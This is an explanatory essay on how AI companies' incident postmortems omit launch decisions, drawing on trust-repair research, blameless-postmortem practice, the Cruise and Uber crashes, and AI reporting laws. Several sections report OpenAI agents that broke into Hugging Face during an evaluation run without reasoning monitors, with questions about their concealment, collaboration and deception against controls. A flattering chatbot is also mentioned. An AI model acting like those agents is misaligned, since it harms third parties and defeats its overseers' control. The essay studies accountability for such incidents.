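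Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argue in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that people judge lapses of competence and lapses of integrity differently. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But most people assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, so they treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character. An apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. The promise should matter more after a lapse of competence, but the admission should matter more after a lapse of integrity, so a denial should work better in that case.

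To test this, they asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that, according to references from her former employer, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Each student was randomly assigned to one of four versions. The applicant was accused either of not knowing the tax rules well enough or of doing it on purpose, and she either apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a separate pilot study, 71 students rated her just before and just after they heard the accusation.

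The table shows average ratings of her integrity on a seven-point scale. The two middle columns come from the pilot and the last two from the main experiment, so comparisons between the two pairs are rough.

| Accusation | Before the accusation | Just after it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the tax rules | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| She did it on purpose | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |

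When the students heard that she hadn't known the rules, an apology restored her integrity rating to its original level, but her competence rating stayed about a point lower than before. When they heard she had acted on purpose, an apology barely helped. Students were also more willing to hire her after she denied deliberate wrongdoing (4.45) than after she apologized for it (3.57). The pattern didn't appear on every measure. Her competence rating, for example, depended on the accusation but hardly at all on her response.

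These students had already heard the accusation, whereas a company writing a postmortem can often decide whether the public hears about a launch decision. If it volunteers a deliberate lapse nobody knew about, it makes the accusation and the apology at once. By the table's figures, its score would then fall from 5.11 to 2.73, while volunteering a bug would not lower it.

The two versions of the interview involved the same tax return and differed only in how they explained the applicant's motive. A launch decision can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI described the GPT-4o override as "the wrong call", which presents it as poor judgment, while the employees' account in The New York Times makes the same decision look more like a lapse of integrity.

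In a second experiment with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added a memo reporting that state regulators had found the applicant guilty or innocent. When the memo confirmed that she had acted deliberately, her integrity rating was low whether she had denied it (2.72) or apologized (2.63). The researchers worried that this rewards lying, since on most measures a false denial was rated little worse than a confession. The important exception was hiring, where students were more willing to hire her if she had apologized (4.07) than if she had denied it (2.82). An AI company's lawyers might advise it to weigh that difference, because reporters and plaintiffs may well find out what a postmortem omitted.

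A company that leaves a decision out of a postmortem isn't exactly denying it, though. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, with participants from two countries, on people who neither confirm nor deny an accusation. It concludes that silence is a poor response to both kinds of lapse, because it does nothing to dispel guilt over an integrity lapse and doesn't promise improvement after a competence lapse. But this finding is about accusations people already know of. Readers who don't know that anyone objected to a launch won't notice the company's silence about it.

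Companies can also admit the decision and point to circumstances that make it easier to forgive. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, found that being guilty of an integrity lapse can be so damaging that any mitigating explanation may be worth offering, even one people are likely to doubt. OpenAI's remark that it had "only" its testers' subjective impressions to go on works as a mitigating explanation, and it may also be true.

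It is less certain how well these findings apply to companies. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi treat an organization's performance failures as lapses of competence and its moral failures as lapses of integrity, and report that apologies work less well for the moral ones. In *Denial outperforms apology*, Fuoli et al. found that denial worked better than apology. But *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, found that an organization's apology helped restore trust because it was more credible than an excuse or a refusal, while also reducing trust in another way. And an AI company's customers, unlike students judging a stranger on video, may have relied on its product for years.

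### What investors reward

Research on business results seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens (2004) read the shareholder letters in the 1975 to 1995 annual reports of 14 companies in pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and industrial equipment. According to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, companies that blamed bad results on themselves, for instance on their managers' poor decisions, had higher stock prices a year later. The researchers calculated that a hypothetical investment in the five companies that blamed themselves most returned 14% to 19% more, after adjustment, than one in the five that blamed others most.

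That is a large difference, but with five companies in each group, one or two unusually successful ones could account for much of it. Tiedens also warned against assuming that the admission caused the gain. She told CFO magazine that executives who really believe a mistake was within their control will probably also change their behavior. If so, the stock may rise because the company fixed the problem.

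A later study by Stephen Ferris, Don Chance and James Cicon had a similar result. Sanders (2016) explains in *Poor Performance and the Value of Corporate Honesty* that they began with 8,658 press releases from 1993 to 2009 and narrowed them to 150 in which a company with problems clearly blamed itself or others. About two-thirds blamed others. The companies that blamed themselves tended to explain their problems in more detail, and their profit margins and earnings growth later improved relative to the others. Sanders cautions that investors may react badly at first. Ferris said in the Holmes Report's *Companies that accept responsibility outperform those that deflect blame* that many of the self-blaming companies' stocks recovered within a year, while the others' never did. Researchers who controlled for more of a company's circumstances haven't always found this benefit.

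These results needn't conflict with the experiments on trust. Managers who blame a bad year on their own poor decisions are admitting a lapse of competence, and the students Kim and colleagues tested also rewarded that kind of apology. The companies in the shareholder studies had invested badly or misread a market, and as far as the studies' summaries show, none had knowingly put customers at risk. The measures also differ, since the students gave their ratings right after a short video and the stock returns covered the following year.

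The shareholder research therefore suggests that an AI company could admit more of its ordinary misjudgments than it does without serious harm. Anthropic's March decision about effort levels is a good example, because the company had a plausible reason for it but misjudged what its users wanted. Anthropic admitted that mistake, and little evidence suggests that naming the responsible team would have done it much more harm.

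Some decisions are also easier to take responsibility for than others. UBC Magazine's *When CEOs admit failures, stock analysts value their companies more highly* praises Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for taking responsibility for the failed purchase of Nokia's phone business, which cost over $7 billion. But his predecessor, Steve Ballmer, had agreed to the deal, so Nadella could admit the failure without having to explain a misjudgment of his own.

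A company can get much of the credit for candor without discussing any decision. According to CFO, the explanations associated with better returns were internal, controllable and specific. A detailed account of a compiler bug meets all three criteria, because the company made the mistake, could have avoided it and explains exactly what it was. Readers who value responsibility may be satisfied even if they learn nothing about who approved the change.

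### Why engineers leave out the blame

Engineers had their own reason for keeping individuals out of postmortems, well before AI companies began publishing them. John Allspaw, who ran engineering at the online marketplace Etsy, explained it in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He argued that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out details, so managers learn less about how people really work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the same accident becomes more likely. In a blameless postmortem, the company promises not to punish people, and in return they explain what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed.

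Allspaw wanted investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time. He quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thought accidents happen because people believe one of the following:

- The bad outcome isn't possible.
- It has no connection to what they are doing.
- The intended result is well worth the risk.

The last belief fairly describes many overrides. Allspaw's theory doesn't require a postmortem to leave out such a decision, and his method would involve asking the person who made it to explain it in detail.

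Google adopted the same principle. Its handbook traces blamelessness to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and warns that people who fear punishment won't report problems. It describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He quickly rolled it back and later told the story at a company-wide meeting, where an audience that included Google's founders applauded him. Colleagues also gave him two small bonuses for how he handled the incident.

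The evidence that blamelessness makes reports more truthful comes mostly from companies that practice it. In a later handbook chapter, Google claims, based on its own experience, that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. At Etsy, employees emailed colleagues to confess mistakes so that others wouldn't repeat them, according to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*. That fits Allspaw's argument, though people are probably more willing to admit that they broke a web page than that they approved something that hurt a customer.

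### How the decision disappears

The same habits can remove a decision from a postmortem when a company prepares it for the public. Suppose the internal report on the medicine assistant reads, "On 3 March the head of product approved the update after reading the pharmacist's report." Before publication, an editor changes "the head of product" to "we", because the company has only one head of product, whom readers could identify. The pharmacist is just as easy to identify, so the editor changes "the pharmacist's report" to "internal review". The published version reads, "After internal review, we approved an update that contained a data-processing error."

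Each edit protects someone, and the final sentence is true. But it now answers only one of the five questions, and readers can't tell that anybody noticed the problem before launch. Leaving out a name does little harm inside the company because colleagues can look it up or ask, but outside readers have only the published text.

Some of the written guidance makes it easier to leave launch decisions out of a postmortem. Google wants postmortems to avoid indicting "any individual or team", so a cautious writer might think that even naming a role is not allowed. The handbook also assumes that everyone involved did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is a useful starting point for an interview, but a writer who treats it as a finding will see no reason to examine the decision.

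Allspaw's essay also concentrates on people close to the failure, at what safety researchers call the "sharp end". Managers, at the "blunt end", appear mostly as people who need to learn from the engineers or who might punish them. The person who approves a launch usually works at the blunt end. A company that copied the practice without considering this would collect a detailed account from the engineer who wrote the script and perhaps never ask the head of product for one.

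Blameless practice can go wrong inside a company too. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, an essay in a newsletter for software engineers, describes teams that never reach the root cause because they shut down any mention of a person's mistake as a breach of blameless culture. The essay distinguishes the absence of blame from the absence of accountability. Someone who bypassed three warnings probably used poor judgment. But if every example in the documentation included the command that skips the warnings, the company has a wider problem. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the report describes what the person did and why.

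Defenders of blameless practice can therefore reply that avoiding blame doesn't require leaving out the decision. The medicine company could write: "The head of product approved the update on 3 March, after three days of A/B results. A pharmacist had reported one adult dose for a toddler. The head of product thought this was a one-off, because the evaluation had found no dosing errors, and wanted to keep a promise to show the update at a trade fair. Our rules didn't require a second opinion." This answers all five questions and makes the decision easier to understand than a bare admission would.

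The reply is convincing about writing, but identifying people by role doesn't protect them equally. A large company may have dozens of on-call engineers, so "the on-call engineer" reveals little to outsiders, while "the head of product" identifies one person, whose name is probably on the company's website. This may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI identified reviewers and on-call staff by role but wrote "we" about their product and launch decisions. Senior people lose more privacy when their roles are given, although they also had the most authority to prevent the failure.

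A company could reasonably promise executives the same protection from punishment that it gives engineers, but it can't protect them from the public or a plaintiff's lawyer. Allspaw's bargain depends on the company controlling what happens to people after they speak, and it loses that control when it publishes the postmortem.

### Who writes and who reads

Engineers who write postmortems also have readers who know how to use them. At Google, they can start from a shared template, and colleagues hold reading clubs and circulate a "postmortem of the month". Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead these reviews, partly because Allspaw's 2012 essay had offered no practical instructions. An engineer explaining an outage at an AI company therefore already knows what a good explanation looks like.

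Anthropic's September 2025 report suited such readers. In *Anthropic*, a blog entry about the report, Willison wrote that he was "really glad" the company had published so much detail, and added that its reputation for reliable service had suffered notably. He hadn't realized how much complexity came from running Claude on several kinds of hardware. He also inferred from the code examples that Anthropic served its models using Python and the software library JAX. A reader like this learns from technical detail even if Claude never gave him a bad answer, and may think better of the company for sharing it.

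Code also lets a company prove what it says about a bug. Another engineer can run Anthropic's example and see the most probable token disappear. Readers can't check a launch decision this way and would have to trust the company's description of the meeting where it was approved. The readers most interested in that meeting include reporters, regulators and lawyers, who are looking for mistakes.

It is also harder to say who would write about a launch decision. The engineers investigating a fault may not have attended the meeting, and the executive who made the decision would be reviewing their own conduct. Executives do explain decisions in shareholder letters, but those are mainly about money, and private companies don't have to publish them.

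Readers responded much less warmly to OpenAI's August 2026 report. Mowshowitz called it "corporate" and thought it covered the expected points, with some good practical measures but little new detail or deep reflection. When OpenAI described its investigation as thorough, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied, "...thorough?" Mowshowitz was far more impressed by the separate report from METR and Redwood, which quoted the models' reasoning.

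Mowshowitz wrote that the report contained two important new pieces of information, both of which raised further questions. One was OpenAI's disclosure that staff had seen the agents' message board in May. In a section heading of his critique, he asked who at OpenAI had known what, and when. An account of a bug can satisfy readers by explaining the mechanism and the repair, but disclosing what one team knew led at least Mowshowitz to want to know what everyone else knew.

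One reader's reaction to each report is too little evidence to conclude that companies get thanks for technical candor and criticism for candor about people. Willison and Mowshowitz write about different things, and readers had more reason to be angry with OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company, than with Anthropic, whose bugs gave users poor answers. Both men had welcomed OpenAI's May 2025 post, which admitted a flawed launch decision. Mowshowitz's complaint in August 2026 was partly that OpenAI had disclosed too little.

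## What outside investigators and reporting laws bring out

Engineers, executives and lawyers inside a company all have reasons to explain a bug more fully than a decision. Outside investigators have fewer of those reasons, and some of their reports do cover more decisions. But investigators mostly answer questions set by someone else, who can leave out the decision to launch.

### Two reports on one crash

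On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' (GM) robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical root cause and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what it had told regulators. In January 2024, Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission and attached a redacted version of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024).

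Exponent's engineers reconstructed the crash from the car's cameras and data logs. To miss the woman, the car would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, roughly when she landed in its lane, but it began only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, but that an attentive one would have noticed hitting something and stayed stopped. Cruise's software located her inaccurately and classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a labeling error in its map kept the software from detecting this. The car drove on at up to 7.7 miles an hour until it detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others.

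Quinn Emanuel's lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that a Slack message had mentioned the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and that more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's first meeting with officials. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company had also left a paralegal primarily responsible for its crash reports to the federal road safety regulator, which requires "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise omitted the dragging from its one-day and ten-day reports and disclosed it in the 30-day report.

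The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They wrote that "there was no captain of the ship". None of the seven AI write-ups compared earlier describes a lack of clear responsibility as bluntly.

| Stage | Exponent's causes | Quinn Emanuel's causes |
|---|---|---|
| Building, testing and approving the software | None given | Excluded from the review |
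| The crash | A frontal impact classified as a side impact, an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, a mislabeled lane edge | Not the subject of the review |
| Telling officials | Not the subject of the analysis | Nobody in charge, no rigorous approval of talking points, a fixation on correcting early press reports |

The first row is nearly empty. Quinn Emanuel left the review of Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and the engineers identified causes in the software and the map. Neither report explains who approved software that could mistake a person under the car for a side impact, what tests it had passed, or whether anyone had raised doubts. Together, the two firms covered a technical fault and the organizational failures after the crash, but not any organizational failure before it.

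The lawyers did, however, answer nearly all of the five questions about the decision to rely on the video. They gave the date, the information Cruise had, and the reason. Employees expected officials to ask questions and were preoccupied with stories wrongly blaming their car for the first collision. The lawyers also reported that some employees worried at the time that regulators hadn't understood the facts. The only unclear answer is which role made the decision, because, according to the lawyers, nobody had taken charge.

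Cruise had less choice about this candor than it suggested. Its cover letter to regulators said its board had decided to publish the report "in full transparency", but on 12 January an administrative law judge had already ordered the company to attach it to a settlement motion due by the end of the month. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM also hoped admitting the failings would help get its cars back on the road. And by then, as Cruise noted in its summary, the chief executive and many of the managers involved had left, so their successors were mostly admitting other people's mistakes.

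Investigators hired by a company may be frank about its incompetence but reluctant to accuse it of dishonesty. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, which paid for the report, and the firm's lawyers didn't interview the regulators who felt misled. They concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead, although two senior employees had been relieved that the Department of Motor Vehicles hadn't noticed the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

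### The safety board and Uber

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency, investigates an accident, it chooses its own questions and can subpoena records. It investigated the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian.

The technical facts alone were enough for a postmortem. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the car detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

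The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of the people who monitored the cars, and a lack of adequate measures against their growing complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the "last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organization.

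Even this finding first blames the person closest to the crash, the same woman prosecutors charged. The rest of it is about the organization, and it led to a recommendation that could not have come from a classification error alone. In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, the NTSB listed the need for requirements on managing safety risks when companies test automated vehicles on public roads.

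"Safety culture" is a broad term, though. Outsiders can learn from the finding that Uber assessed risk badly, but it doesn't describe any manager's role or identify any particular decision. An independent agency can establish that a company had organizational failures without producing anything close to a full account of how it made its decisions.

### What OpenAI asked METR and Redwood

No agency like the NTSB investigates AI incidents, so after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers. It was under pressure to disclose more, but many of the public questions were about the models. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking. The article also includes a security company's list of eight undisclosed aspects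 of the attack, but who at OpenAI had approved or supervised the test is not on it.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions on 29 July, with all others out of scope. The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of the agents' actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

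OpenAI set the window at 26 June to 13 July, wider than the dates Forlini reported, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The window included the on-call advice of 27 June, after which the evaluation continued. That advice was still outside the review's scope, because none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had done.

Several management decisions fell outside the review for the same reason:

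- accepting the advice of 27 June
- restarting the evaluations on 7 July
- running them without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning
- answering the employees who, according to The New York Times, had warned executives about monitoring

The review also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

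Within those limits, the investigators had generous access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

METR and Redwood wrote the text, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI also made other comments, and the reviewers changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. In a candid footnote, they added that they knew a review like theirs might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this had affected some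 of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Any review that a company can decline to repeat is open to the same pressure.

A commenter on a copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI, not the reviewers, and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if necessary. That would help only if the investigators also asked about management. METR had published its own outline of an independent investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's root cause analysis would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned countermeasures would work. Those important questions were missing from OpenAI's seven, but investigators who asked them would still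 be looking for the root cause in the model. METR's expertise is in AI systems, much as Exponent's is in engineering, and researchers tend to look for causes they know how to test.

### What the law requires companies to report

When a law requires a report, the company doesn't choose which questions to answer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific about what a report should contain. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have rules for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

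| Rule | Required contents | Required causes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Dates, harm, the chain of events, the company's response and "a root cause analysis", among other items | The model's outputs and what contributed to them, including failed safeguards | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | The date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model | None | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
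| New York, RAISE Act | The same four items | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The lists of what a company must report in California (Counsel Stack's copy of the statute) and New York (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) match almost word for word. Neither requires the company to give a cause, technical or organizational, so it could comply with a few sentences about what its model did.

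New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Short forms suit these deadlines because a company may not know the cause of an incident by then. California lets a company amend its report later but doesn't require it to. The EU code does require follow-up reports, which gives investigators time to find causes, but its root cause analysis centers on the model's outputs. A company could mention a hasty approval as part of the chain of events, and an official could ask about one, but the code has no separate entry for it. The code's rules on risk management may be more useful, because they require companies to define in advance who is responsible for managing severe risks. A company that has done this can't easily claim later that nobody was responsible.

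Many of the failures described so far wouldn't trigger the American rules. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A flattering chatbot or a forgetful coding assistant falls far below that. The Hugging Face break-in physically injured nobody, so it would probably count only if officials decided that the agents had used deception against OpenAI's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

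The public sees little of what companies do report. SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility", according to CalMatters (2025), and the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the law calls for anonymized and aggregated information, so the details of any one launch decision would probably be lost. Reports in New York and the EU also go to officials rather than the public. In New York the attorney general enforces the law and private citizens can't sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

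### Employees as a source

Employees can describe decisions that companies don't have to report, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's deadlines came from them. The law protects only some of these disclosures. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover talking to a newspaper. It would also do little for an engineer who reported that managers had cut short a test of a chatbot's personality, because the danger would seldom be catastrophic. LawAI adds that outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations.

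OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang raised the question of how freely employees may talk to invited investigators. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October 2026 and told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). METR and Redwood had published their review about five weeks earlier.

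The researchers answered a week later with an open letter and posts on X. According to The Indian Express, Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In the letter, the researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

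OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models, but declined to argue the case in public because they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

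Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have a good reason to withhold details about former employees, but without them outsiders can't check what the breach was. The researchers' accounts are first-hand, but they concern conversations that nobody else has described. Both sides could be partly right, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly in another case. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to retreat from outside assessment. In general it has not done so, since it signed agreements with four assessors in November.

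METR and Redwood couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on its researchers to explain the data. Even so, after the dispute, employees who help with future reviews will have to guess how much explanation is too much, and cautious ones will probably say less.

### Slower reports and more guarded ones

Outside inquiries take time. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing on their questions, and Quinn Emanuel finished its report three months after Cruise hired it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) came out 20 months after the crash. At that pace, an investigation of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have ended in December 2026, ten months after OpenAI's planned retirement of the model. By then, its technical findings would have been mostly of historical interest. Findings about who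 could approve a launch over testers' doubts would have been more useful, because the same people and rules may govern the next model.

Fear of an inquiry may also lead companies to write less down. An engineer who expects investigators to read the incident channel might phone a colleague instead, and a company that expects a harsh review might not invite one. Cruise's experience could encourage such caution, since the company lost much of its leadership and faced inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But its worst troubles began when it said too little. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit partly because of the omission, three months before the lawyers' report existed.

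The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation and road accidents, partly avoids this problem. Companies can't decline its investigations, so it has no need to soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Congress has also barred plaintiffs from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still gather the underlying facts themselves. An AI company that let outsiders examine its launch decisions today would do so voluntarily and without that protection.
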